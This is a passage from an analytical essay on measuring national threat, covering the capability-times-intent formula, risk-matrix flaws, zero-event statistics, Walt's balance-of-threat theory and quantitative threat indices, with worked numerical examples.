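The difficulty arises because points with the same product lie on a curve that slopes downwards, since more of one quantity makes up for less of the other, while the edges of the cells are vertical and horizontal. Wherever two cells share an edge, a curve of equal risk crosses it, and some points on the "lower" side have a larger product than some points on the "higher" side. So a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. A two-by-two matrix can't meet the requirements, and a three-by-three matrix with three colours can meet them only if its left column and bottom row are green, its top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow.

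In threat assessment, that layout can give the lower rating to the actor with the higher product. Suppose capability runs along the bottom and intent up the side, each divided into equal thirds. An actor with capability 1 and intent 0.3 falls in the bottom row, which is green, and has a product of 0.30. An actor with 0.35 for both is yellow, although its product is less than half as large, at about 0.12. This can happen even with the only colouring that passes Cox's tests, because the tests guarantee the correct order only between red and green.

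Matrices perform worst when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose the capability and intent of every actor in a set add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two grid divides each scale at 0.5. An actor at (0.2, 0.55) gets one "high" and a medium rating overall, while an actor at (0.4, 0.35) gets two "lows" and a low rating. Their products are 0.11 and 0.14, so the grid ranks them in the wrong order. It does the same for every pair in this set that it rates differently, so an agency would do better to choose between them at random. Eight to Late describes such negative correlations as quite common for probability and impact. Capability and intent would be negatively correlated in a mix of strong but cautious states and weak but eager groups.

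These findings had little effect on practice at first. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* looked for a response in the public health literature six years later and found hardly any. This may be partly because many users never relied on the scores. Talbot (2018), writing for risk managers, says that matrices keep workshops focused and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased people can get misleading results from matrices, but points out that Cox himself advised using them "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", rather than abandoning them. Krisper, by contrast, would replace them with estimates in real units and explicit ranges.

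The evidence on whether matrices help people think is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which a matrix did not always convey risks better than plain text. Labels that showed the uneven steps between categories improved understanding. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from work at the European Food Safety Authority, says that matrices add structure and transparency, but that each level of the result must have a clear meaning, preferably a quantitative one. It cites work by Bull and Watt in which different people reached vastly different ratings.

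Talbot's reply is a good defence of the grid, but not of the multiplication. A meeting can put X in one cell and Y in another and argue about both without calculating their scores of 5 and 4. If an agency needs an answer for every cell, its staff can agree on all twenty-five and use the matrix as a look-up table. That takes longer than multiplying, but X's entry is then a decision staff have made about strong but reluctant actors, which colleagues who disagree can challenge directly.

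## What happens when one term is close to zero?

The formula's most distinctive claim is that if either term is zero, the threat is zero, however large the other term is. Under the formula, a country with thousands of warheads and no wish to use them poses no threat, and neither does a fanatic with no means of attack. This holds only if capability and intent are measured on scales with a true zero.

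### British and North Korean weapons

The best case for the claim comes from the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who wrote in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that 500 British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than 5 North Korean ones, because the British are its friends and the North Koreans are not. The numbers were illustrative, since North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006. Wendt was arguing against neorealists, who explain international politics by the distribution of material power among states. He thought that weapons affect relations between governments only through what they know and expect of each other. He added that neorealists would probably agree with the example, but that their theory could not account for it.

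Wendt observed that a British build-up would be less threatening to the United States than a North Korean one. The formula gives the same result because it multiplies any increase in capability by the level of intent. If intent is zero, extra weapons add nothing to the threat.

However, the comparison doesn't show that British intent is zero. If the harm an arsenal can do is proportional to its size, Britain ranks below North Korea as long as its intent is less than a hundredth of North Korea's. For example, if British intent is 0.0004 and North Korean intent is 0.05, the products are 500 × 0.0004 = 0.2 for Britain and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 for North Korea.

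Wendt accepts that states can never be completely certain of each other's intentions, but he notes that he can't be certain of walking to class safely either, and that "possibility is not probability". This is a good answer to anyone who treats every arsenal as a threat merely because its owner could use it. But someone still has to estimate the probability, and when it is small, the threat estimate depends heavily on its exact value.

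### Small numbers and large errors

Suppose an actor has a capability of 0.4 and an intent of 0.001 a year, or one attempt in a thousand years on average. The product is 0.0004. If the actor doubles its capability to 0.8, the product rises to only 0.0008. If capability stays at 0.4 but the analyst has mistaken an intent of 0.01 for 0.001, the true product is 0.004, ten times the estimate.

Doubling either term doubles the product, so the same proportional change in either has the same effect. But a smaller estimate can be too low by a larger factor. Because a probability can't exceed 1, true capability can be at most two and a half times an estimate of 0.4, while true intent could be up to a thousand times an estimate of 0.001. Few people can judge whether a government would attack once in a hundred years or once in a thousand. An analyst who spends far more time on this actor's capability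 than on its intent has probably divided the time badly.

Doctors meet the same difficulty with rare diseases. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) considers a screening test that had given no false alarms in about 13,000 newborns, for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. If the false-alarm rate is really zero, a baby who tests positive certainly has the disorder. If the rate is 1 in 13,000, the chance falls to 4.9%, because 250,000 babies would produce about nineteen false alarms and one true case. Reducing the share of real cases the test detects from 100% to 90% only lowers that chance to 4.5%. As with the threat formula, the result depends almost entirely on whether a very small number is zero, although this calculation isn't a simple product.

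### Why "no sign of intent" is not "no intent"

Analysts often rate an actor's intent at or near zero because the actor has never attacked. The rule of three, from statistics, shows how much such a record can prove.

Suppose an actor has the same probability *p* of attempting an attack each year, independently of other years. The probability of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely such a run becomes, and by convention statisticians rule out values of *p* that would give it a chance below 5%. The largest value left satisfies

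(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the upper limit for *p* is about 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three for samples of more than 30, as a reminder to surgeons who claimed that none of their patients had died. For an actor with 30 quiet years, the upper limit is 3/30, or about 10% a year. It would take 3,000 quiet years to lower the limit to 0.1% a year.

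The rule also holds only if the analyst would have noticed an attempt. If half of all attempts fail without outsiders hearing of them, the yearly chance of seeing one is *p*/2, and the limit on *p* doubles to 20%. Years in which the actor had no weapon shouldn't count, since they give no evidence of what it would do with one. The years also aren't really independent, because the same cautious leader may have been in charge for twenty of them.

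Leaders' public statements are not a reliable guide to their intent. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, leaders often misrepresent when and how they intend to act, and intelligence agencies have often had good reason to discount their speeches.

Even so, 3/*n* is an upper limit, not a best estimate. Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952, and when Wendt's article appeared 43 years later, it had never used one against the United States. The rule gives an upper limit of about 7% a year, but nobody in Washington would have accepted that as an estimate of the risk. American confidence in Britain rested on much more than the absence of an attack, including a military alliance and close knowledge of how the British government worked.

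*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how to include such knowledge. In its example, an old X-ray dye causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old dye. But suppose that, before seeing the data, doctors expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one and were 95% sure its risk was below 0.75%. Combining those beliefs with the data from the 167 patients gives an estimated risk of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

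The weakness of this method is that the answer depends on the starting beliefs, especially when the record is short. Winkler and colleagues tried several starting points that statisticians use to represent knowing almost nothing. After ten trials without an event, the upper limit ranged from almost zero to 24%. Two analysts with the same ten-year record of no events can therefore disagree widely about intent even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

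Using the upper limit for everyone would mostly rank actors by how long anyone has watched them. A friendly state founded five years ago would get a limit of about 45% a year, far above the limit for an old enemy that had stayed quiet for fifty years.

A starting belief of exactly zero causes a different problem, because no evidence can change it. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a neighbour is planning an attack at 0.1%, then receives a report that is fifty times more likely if the neighbour is planning one than if it isn't. The chance rises to nearly 5%. A colleague who started at zero stays there however many such reports arrive, because fifty times zero is still zero. Statisticians therefore advise reserving zero for things that are logically impossible.

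### Today's intent and the next decade

A government's intent can change in days, after a coup or a border clash, while building a fleet takes years. A threat score based on today's intent can therefore be right for this month and badly wrong for the next ten years.

The end of the Cold War shows how much can depend on one leader. Wendt credits Mikhail Gorbachev with reassessing Western intentions, but says that someone else in his place might have responded more aggressively to the Soviet Union's decline. The missiles would have been the same under either leader. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo gives an example in the other direction, suggesting that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British decision-makers in the 1930s had understood the extent of Nazi Germany's intentions for Europe.

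Theorists have built models of how such changes unfold. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent" on the stability*, describes a long history of models of military capability over time, and more recent ones that follow relations between nations from friendship to hostility and treat those relations as intent. A planner can do something simpler, which is to estimate capability and intent for each year of the planning period, multiply them year by year, and average the products:

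average threat = (*c*₁*i*₁ + *c*₂*i*₂ + … + *c*ₜ*i*ₜ) / *t*,

where *c* is capability, *i* is intent and *t* is the number of years.

Suppose a friendly neighbour has capability 0.8 and intent 0.001, and there is a 20% chance that a hostile government with intent 0.2 takes over after five years and stays. Weighted by probability, average intent in the later years is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0408.

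| Years | Capability | Average intent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| 6–10 | 0.8 | 0.0408 | 0.0326 |
| Average over ten years | 0.8 | 0.0209 | 0.0167 |

The ten-year average is about twenty times today's figure, and almost all of it comes from a future government. The chance of at least one successful attack during the decade is about 12%.

If capability also changes over time, it matters whether we multiply or average first. Suppose the neighbour is building its forces, and its capability is 0.2 for the first five years and 0.8 for the next five. Multiplying capability by intent for each year and then averaging the products gives 0.0164. Averaging capability and intent separately and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.0209 = 0.0105, which is too low because the forces are strongest in the years when a hostile government might control them.

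The 20% in this example is a guess, as any real planner's figure would be. But leaving it out amounts to guessing zero, which is harder to defend over ten years than over ten days. The American warning officers who ignored British and French submarines were right to use current intent because they were watching for attacks in the near future, but someone ordering an air-defence system that will take eight years to build would need to estimate future intent. Planners who distrust all such guesses sometimes set intent to its maximum instead.

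### Accident, theft and miscalculation

The product covers only deliberate attacks, so it can be zero while an arsenal is still dangerous. A warhead can go off in a fire even if its owner wishes nobody any harm. Since this kind of harm doesn't depend on the owner's intent, it needs a term of its own:

total probability of harm ≈ (capability × intent) + probability of accidental harm.

The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice any year with both an attack and an accident, but the error is negligible when both probabilities are small.

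Suppose each of 500 well-guarded weapons has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident in any year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 0.0005, which is higher than the 0.0004 chance of a deliberate attack by an actor with capability 0.4 and intent 0.001. Five badly kept weapons with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each would carry the same accident risk. For a friendly country with a large arsenal, accidents may make up nearly all of the risk, which better locks and safer designs would reduce, rather than diplomacy.

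Theft also needs its own term, because the thief's intent replaces the owner's. That term is the chance that somebody steals a weapon multiplied by the chance that the thief then uses it successfully.

Miscalculation is harder to place in the formula. Stigler (2016) recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". Neither government had set out to start a nuclear war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that states can end up worse off even when all of them want to keep things as they are. If intent means a settled wish to attack, it was close to zero in 1962, and the danger of war belongs in the added term. If intent means the probability that a government attacks for any reason, including panic, it already includes that danger, and adding a separate term would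 count it twice. Analysts can use either definition if they apply it consistently.

A defender of Singer can fairly say that his equation described the threat governments see in each other and was never meant to cover accidents. Leaving accidents out does harm only if someone takes "no threat" to mean "no danger".

### Strong intent and little capability

A capability close to zero is reassuring when an actor would need an army or a navy to carry out the threat, because other governments can usually see it building one. It is much less reassuring when a determined actor can buy, borrow or improvise what it lacks.

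On 11 September 2001, nineteen men with links to al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners. As Vandepeer recounts, they flew two into the World Trade Center and a third into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field after passengers tried to retake it. Nearly 3,000 people died. A list of al-Qaeda's own weapons would have contained nothing that could destroy a skyscraper. The hijackers gained that capability that morning by seizing planes from two US airlines.

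Multiplying the two terms can still work when capability looks close to zero. Capability includes access, so an estimate that covers only what a group owns is too low. Suppose a group has intent 0.9 and a 0.01 chance of success with its current weapons, which gives a product of 0.009. Suppose also that it has a 0.3 chance of getting better weapons before it attacks, which would raise its chance of success to 0.4. Its capability is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.127, and the product is about 0.114, nearly thirteen times as large.

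The 0.3 is hard to estimate because it depends on what the group can get hold of and whether anyone in it has thought of using it. In 2005, the London attackers killed 56 people with home-made bombs, in what Vandepeer describes as the largest attack on the city since the Second World War. An analyst who takes a terrorist group's lack of weapons as a sign of low threat may therefore get no warning of an attack.

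## How do Walt's four sources of threat combine?

Governments looking for allies have to decide which of their possible enemies is the most dangerous. The political scientist Stephen Walt built a theory of alliances on that decision, first in a 1985 article, "Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power", and then in a book. Like Singer, he uses "threat" to mean the danger that governments see in another state. Walt lists four sources of threat but gives no rule for combining them, whereas Singer multiplied his two terms.

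### Why the strongest state may not be the most threatening

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) argues that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which he calls balance-of-threat theory. Traditional balance-of-power theory holds instead that they ally against whichever state is strongest. Walt also argues that states ally against a threatening state far more often than they "bandwagon", which means siding with it.

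The two world wars fit Walt's theory better than they fit a theory based on power alone. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, and Germany and Austria-Hungary had 19.2%. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, the American, British and French share was 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together spent about four and a half times as much on defence as Germany. In both wars, countries kept joining the side that was already stronger, or stayed on it when victory was certain.

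A defender of the older theory could reply that governments fear the strongest single state, however large the coalition against it, but this reply works less well after 1945. *Keeping the World Off-Balance*, Walt's chapter in Ikenberry's *America Unrivaled* (2002), points out that the United States then had nearly half of the world economy and was the only country with atomic weapons, yet most of the other major powers did not ally against it. The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States even further ahead. By the end of the 1990s, according to Ikenberry, it accounted for roughly 80% of the world's military research and development, and no coalition had formed against it.

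### The four factors

Walt's 2002 chapter explains why each factor makes a state more threatening:

- Aggregate power is a state's total resources. Other governments worry about a very powerful state because they can never be sure how it will use its power.
- Geographic proximity matters because a state's ability to project power declines with distance.
- Offensive power is the ability to endanger another state's territory or political stability. Long-range, mobile forces provide it, and so can an ideology that might spread to other countries.
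- Aggressive intentions are the hostile aims that others believe a state has. A known aggressor is hard to appease, so its potential victims have more reason to build a coalition that can stop it.

Some of the four sources depend on which state is judging the threat. The United States is far from Germany and close to Cuba, so it has no single score for proximity and therefore no single level of threat. Walt writes that, to the medium powers of Europe and Asia, the Soviet Union combined all four sources in an especially alarming way. The United States was stronger, but it was an ocean away, and none of the major powers seemed to fear that it would try to conquer them.

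Walt's central claim is that, other things being equal, an increase in any of the factors makes other states more likely to see a threat. In symbols,

threat = *f*(power, proximity, offensive power, intentions),

where *f* rises with each of the four. Adding the factors satisfies this condition, and so does multiplying them if every score is positive. Taking the minimum doesn't quite satisfy it, because an increase in any factor other than the lowest leaves the result unchanged. Many other formulas would also pass, and Walt does not choose among them. Seventeen years after his first article, he wrote that no one had "yet devised a valid way to aggregate the different components of threat". He added that each component can be difficult to measure and that it is sometimes hard to tell which of several threats is the most serious.

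His example is Central and Eastern Europe before the Second World War. Governments there put up little joint resistance to Nazi Germany because they also feared one another and the Soviet Union.

### A distant power and a hostile neighbour

Suppose a government has to decide which of two states to ally against. One is a distant great power with mostly friendly aims, and the other is a weak but hostile neighbour. The government scores both from 0 to 1 on each factor. Assume for now that these are ratio scales, so that multiplying the scores is meaningful.

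| | Distant power | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Geographic proximity | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Offensive power | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive intentions | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Product | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Adding the four sources together makes the distant power the greater threat, multiplying them makes the neighbour the greater threat, and taking the lowest of the four gives a tie. Even a government with full information about both states might therefore not know which to ally against, because the answer depends on how it combines the sources.

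Even if the factors are added, the ranking depends on their weights, which may not be equal. If intentions count for *w* times as much as each of the other factors, the distant power scores 2.1 + 0.2*w* and the neighbour scores 1.5 + 0.7*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 1.2. A government that gives intentions 10% more weight than each of the other factors will therefore fear the distant power more, while one that gives them 30% more weight will fear the neighbour more.

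Weights work differently in a product, since doubling every state's score for intentions doesn't change the ranking. To make a factor count for more or less, the government has to apply an exponent to it. Taking the square root of the intentions scores, for example, reduces their influence and moves the distant power ahead of the neighbour, with a score of about 0.080 against 0.067.

Without a rule or weights for combining the four factors, Walt's claim ranks one state as more threatening than another only when it is at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one. If the factors were unrelated and there were no ties, each state would have an even chance of leading on each factor. A given state would lead on all four with probability 1/16, so the probability that either state did would be 1/8, and the theory would leave seven pairs in eight unranked. With only two factors, such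 as capability and intent, it would leave half of them unranked. Real factors are related, since rich states can usually afford more offensive weapons, so the true share of unranked pairs under Walt's four factors is probably lower than seven in eight.

### Explaining alliances after the event

Without a rule for combining the four factors, almost any alliance is easy to explain after it forms. A follower of Walt can cite proximity and intentions if the government in the example allies against the neighbour, or aggregate and offensive power if it allies against the distant power. Only an alliance against a state that scored lower on all four factors would clearly contradict the theory.

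The absence of an alliance is also hard to interpret. Walt argues that governments prefer to let others contain a threat, and that they stop balancing against a growing power once resistance seems futile. The lack of a coalition against the United States in the 1990s could therefore mean that other states saw little threat, or that they saw a threat too strong to resist. Walt partly accepts both explanations, although they imply very different levels of danger.

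One remedy is to keep the same weights from case to case. If the government allies against the neighbour, *w* must be above 1.2. Suppose that in a second case it allies against a strong state with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, in the table's order, rather than against a weaker and more hostile one with 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. That choice requires *w* to be below 1.6. A third alliance that made sense only with a weight of 2 would refute this version of the theory.

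The scores would also have to come from evidence that existed before each alliance. This is hardest for intentions. A historian who knows that Britain and France later fought Germany will find it hard to judge how aggressive Germany looked to them in 1935. If she infers its perceived intentions from the alliance against it, she can't then use those intentions to explain the alliance.

### Evidence from the Middle East

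Walt's best answer is that evidence could disprove his broader claims even if his theory can't rank every pair of states. Using cases mainly from the Middle East, he concluded that states balance far more often than they bandwagon. He also found that ideology is a weaker motive than balancing, and that many alliances that look ideological are responses to threats. Neither foreign aid nor political penetration, he found, is by itself a powerful cause of alignment. The evidence could have contradicted each of these findings, and American policy during the Cold War had often assumed the opposite, for example in the fear that allies would defect if the United States withdrew from Vietnam. When Walt later studied Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, he again concluded that threats explained their alliances better than power alone.

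Snyder (1991), in *Alliances, balance, and stability*, a review essay that discusses Walt's book, gives two reasons for caution. First, Walt himself recognised that the Middle East consisted of several regional powers in a world dominated by two superpowers, and that its states therefore tended to prefer superpower support to alliances with each other. States with no superpower to turn to might choose differently. Second, the diplomacy of the 1930s, when several East European governments aligned with Germany, doesn't support the claim that balancing predominates, although Snyder grants that the decade was hardly typical.

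The Middle Eastern cases are better evidence that states balance than of how they weigh the four factors. A long series of cases could in principle narrow down the weights, as in the example above, but Walt did not use his to estimate any. Later researchers tried to use a fixed rule to measure threat from data.

A list of causes can be useful even without an equation. If each factor increases the threat, a government can tell whether a change in any one of them will raise or lower it. Before 1914, Germany's leaders ignored the possibility that France and Russia, or Britain and Russia, would align, and Germany's own actions then helped bring about both alignments. The leaders didn't need to know each factor's relative weight to see that looking more aggressive would give their neighbours a reason to cooperate.

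Walt used the list in the same way to advise the United States in 2002. The country could not move away from its neighbours or quickly change its share of world power, so he recommended working on the other two factors. He suggested that it be slow to use force, and that it generally avoid large-scale military action unless at least one other major power was willing to join.

The list is less helpful when a policy raises one factor and lowers another. Suppose the United States brought its troops home from Europe and spent the savings on long-range bombers. Its troops would be further away, but it would be better able to strike distant targets. Walt thinks American ground forces in Europe or Asia worry other states less than the American capacity to hit targets almost anywhere, but that judgment about how much each factor counts doesn't follow from his theory.

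### Is a theory that includes intentions still realist?

Walt is a realist. In international relations, realists explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. Legro and Moravcsik's *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999) argues that many recent realists have given up what made realism distinctive. When power alone failed to explain events, these writers brought in other causes, such as what states want and believe, and often treated them as more important than power. In Legro and Moravcsik's view, this left realism with only the assumption that states act rationally in a world without a government above them, which rival theories can also accept.

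They divide theories by the kind of cause each emphasises. Realism is about material power, liberal theory about states' preferences, "epistemic" theory about shared beliefs, and institutionalist theory about international institutions. In this scheme, an aggressive aim is a preference, and a neighbour's perception of that aim is a belief. Walt's fourth factor therefore seems to belong to liberal or epistemic theory rather than to realism.

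The charge is partly about labels, though Legro and Moravcsik deny that it is a semantic quibble. If a historian shows that governments feared Germany because of its aims, and realists count this as a success for realism, readers will draw the wrong conclusion about which theory the evidence supports. But the argument allows that intentions influence alliances. They think recent realist research has strengthened the liberal, epistemic and institutionalist theories, which would make little sense if preferences and beliefs explained nothing.

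They also complain that the newer theories are less determinate, meaning they leave more outcomes open. This is a fair criticism of a theory with four unweighted factors, but a theory based only on power also leaves a good deal open. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern exponent, expected the balance of power to return after the Cold War but, as Ikenberry notes, his theory could not predict when. The older writers were also less strict than the contrast suggests. Snyder observes that those who describe balancing against power alone sometimes also warn that a powerful state may develop aggressive intentions.

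### Walt's factors and Singer's two terms

Three of Walt's factors seem to belong under capability and one under intent. Multiplying the three makes physical sense if the government defines aggregate power as the size of a state's forces, offensive power as the share of those forces that can attack, and proximity as the fraction of the attacking force that can reach the target. Their product is then the force that arrives. In the table this is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the distant power and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the neighbour. Multiplying by intentions gives 0.036 and 0.056 again, which is Singer's formula with capability split into three parts.

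The result depends heavily on those definitions. If the score for offensive power already measures the size of a state's attacking forces, multiplying it by aggregate power counts their size twice. Leaving out aggregate power keeps the distant power's score at 0.036 but raises the neighbour's to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, nearly eight times the distant power's.

The four factors do not divide quite neatly into capability and intent. Walt notes that distance also makes territorial disputes less likely, so proximity affects a state's motives as well as its reach. His wording can blur the division further. He says an imbalance of threat exists when one state or coalition is significantly more "dangerous" than the next, and Snyder objects that this does not separate each side's resolve from its capabilities. A strong but reluctant coalition and a weak but determined one could be equally dangerous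 in that sense, but a government would need different policies for each.

The two approaches differ most when intentions seem harmless. Singer's formula then puts the threat close to zero, however large the arsenal. Walt thinks great power is worrying in itself because nobody can be sure how its owner will use it, and he never says that good intentions cancel the other three factors.

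## Do numerical measures of threat behave like a product?

Numerical measures of threat behave only partly like a product. One threat index, calculated by a fixed rule from data on other states, counts friendly states as zero threat however strong they are, as Singer's formula would, but it treats all unfriendly states as equally hostile. Another method estimates the probability of a deadly dispute without assuming that capability and intent are multiplied together. Experiments on how people judge threat fit the formula less well, because people who feel powerful can see more danger than people who don't.

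### Turning power, distance and intent into numbers

The usual measure of capability is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, which Singer founded. It averages a state's shares of the world total for six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. If those shares are 3%, 2%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 4%, their average is 4%, so the state's CINC score is 0.04.

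Because the index averages its components, a state with no steel industry can still score well. The score has a true zero, so it makes sense to multiply it by another quantity, but it measures the resources for a long war better than the ability to carry out a particular attack. Two of the six components count civilians as well as soldiers, and none counts nuclear warheads.

A measure of threat can discount a state's power gradually with distance. If a state loses a tenth of its usable power with every 1,000 kilometres, a score of 0.04 falls to 0.04 × 0.9³, or about 0.029, at 3,000 kilometres. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006), a working paper on why alliances end early, uses a simpler cut-off from the political scientist Zeev Maoz. It counts only neighbours and major powers, since most other states could not fight effectively far from home.

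Intent is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers usually substitute the similarity of two states' alliances, or of their votes at the United Nations. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* traces the use of alliances for this purpose back to work by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita in 1975. A common measure is the S-score, which Signorino and Ritter introduced in 1999. In a simple version, researchers grade each state's commitment to every other state from 0 for no alliance to 3 for a defence pact, and then compare two states' lists:

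S = 1 − 2 × (sum of the differences) / (largest possible sum).

The score runs from −1 for opposite lists to 1 for identical ones. Suppose two governments each have a defence pact with one of ten other states, but not with the same one. The differences add up to 3 + 3 = 6 out of a possible 30, so S = 1 − 2 × 6/30 = 0.6. If both governments cancelled their pacts, S would rise to 1, even if they still hated each other. Having no allies counts as agreement, which helps explain why scores tend to be high. Leeds and Savun report a median of 0.775 between 1816 and 2000, for pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power.

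### A threat index, step by step

Leeds and Savun studied 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and measured the threat each member faced each year. They cite Singer and Walt for the view that threat depends on intentions as well as capabilities. They count a foreign state as a threat if it is a neighbour or a major power, has no alliance with the member, and has an S-score with the member below 0.775. The total threat is the sum of those states' CINC scores.

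The table applies the rule to one imaginary member, with invented numbers.

| Foreign state | CINC | Neighbour or major power? | Ally? | S-score | Adds to threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a major power | 0.15 | Yes | No | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Q, a neighbour | 0.04 | Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| R, a neighbour | 0.03 | Yes | No | 0.80 | 0 |
| T, a major power | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | 0.70 | 0 |
| U, a distant small state | 0.03 | No | No | 0.10 | 0 |
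| Total | | | | | 0.19 |

This measure is a product if each test counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. T is the strongest state in the table but adds nothing to the total because it is an ally, just as British missiles added nothing for Betts's warning officers. But among the states that pass, the degree of hostility makes no difference. If relations with P collapsed and its S-score fell to −0.5, the total would stay at 0.19. If R's score fell from 0.80 to 0.77, the total would rise to 0.22.

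The cut-off has an advantage over multiplying CINC by a graded measure of hostility, because the S-score has no natural point at which hostility is zero. If hostility is measured as the S-score's distance below 1, P's product is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 and Q's is 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032. If it is measured as the distance below 0.7, the products are 0.015 and 0.020, and Q becomes the greater threat. The cut-off avoids this problem, although researchers still have to choose where to set it.

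Leeds and Savun recorded a decrease in threat when either member's total had fallen by more than 30% since the alliance began. If P's score fell from 0.15 to 0.10, the imaginary member's total would drop by 26%, which is too little to count. A fall to 0.09 would count, since the total would drop by 32%. After a decrease, alliances ended early, through violation or renegotiation, at a 62% higher rate. With other cut-offs, the relationship had the same direction but was not statistically significant. Leeds and Savun call their measure "quite approximate and probably very noisy".

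The 62% gives the index some support, but it doesn't show that counting friends as zero works better than another way of combining the same data. A new alliance can also affect two of Leeds and Savun's explanations for why governments drop old ones. If the imaginary member signed a pact with P, its measured threat would immediately fall from 0.19 to 0.04, and the pact would also count as a new outside alliance, which they treat as a separate possible reason. That makes it hard to tell whether a government left its old ally because the danger had passed or because it had found a better partner.

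An index of threats from foreign states also misses dangers at home. *Threats at Home and Abroad* (2021) suggests that this omission is why earlier research struggled to find a consistent link between external threat and new alliances. In its data for 1946 to 2009, external threats encouraged defence pacts, while internal threats that raised the risk of civil war encouraged pacts that promised only consultation. A government facing rebels might therefore look safe on the index but still have good reason to seek allies.

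### The probability of a deadly dispute

A different approach defines threat as the estimated probability that a country will end up in a violent dispute. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) used this measure in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* to study why some countries spend more on their armed forces than others. An earlier version, *The Effects of the Security Environment on Military Expenditures*, covers 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. It first estimates the probability that each pair of countries will have a fatal militarised dispute, a military confrontation in which somebody dies. It then combines the estimates for all of a country's pairs into a yearly probability that the country will be involved in such a dispute.

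Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a fatal dispute with one neighbour, 1% with another and 0.5% with a third. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one dispute is

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%.

The multiplication here combines the chances of avoiding each dispute, not capability and intent. It assumes that the disputes are independent, which is a strong assumption because a fight with one neighbour may draw in its allies. But researchers can check the resulting probability against what happens.

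Researchers use past disputes to estimate how much power or friendship should count, so they do not have to decide in advance. The result can still be close to a product, because they often estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event with logistic regression, in which each factor multiplies the odds. Suppose a pair of countries has a 0.1% chance of a fatal dispute, a shared border multiplies the odds by 10, and an old rivalry multiplies them by 5. A pair with both has a chance of about 4.8%, close to the 5% from multiplying the probability itself by 50. The main difference from Singer's formula is that no factor can reduce the risk to zero. Good relations with Britain would make a dispute very unlikely, but a very large British arsenal could still add a little to the risk.

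In this measure, a dispute with one death counts the same as a world war. The measure also includes disputes that the country starts itself, so a government planning an invasion can raise its own "external threat". That is odd if threat means what others might do, but it makes more sense in a study of military spending, because an aggressor also needs weapons.

*Forecasting military expenditure* started from the model of Nordhaus and colleagues and tested which variables help predict spending. Past spending and a country's economy and institutions helped most, while the security environment seemed less important than expected. Dropping the weak predictors made the forecasts slightly more accurate. This doesn't prove that governments ignore threats. A country that has faced the same enemy for thirty years already has a large military budget, so last year's spending reflects much of the information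 a threat measure could add.

### Why the test needs an interaction term

To test whether threat behaves like a product, researchers must measure it separately from capability and intent, because an index that multiplies the two behaves like a product by design. *The geopolitical threat index* provides a separate measure for the United States, applying machine learning to news summaries from *The New York Times* between 1861 and 2017 to track which foreign states seemed threatening, and how strongly. Researchers can also ask people how threatened they feel.

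Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero (2007) varied both power and shared identity in their experiments and found that people on the stronger side perceived less military threat. Both a product and a sum predict this if people judge a rival's capability relative to their own. Only a product predicts that power matters less when the two sides share an identity, which presumably makes hostile intent seem less likely.

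Suppose a weak rival has capability 0.2 and a strong one 0.8, and that perceived intent is 0.1 with a shared identity and 0.5 without one. If threat is a product, the four combinations give these results:

| | Weak rival | Strong rival | Effect of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| No shared identity | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

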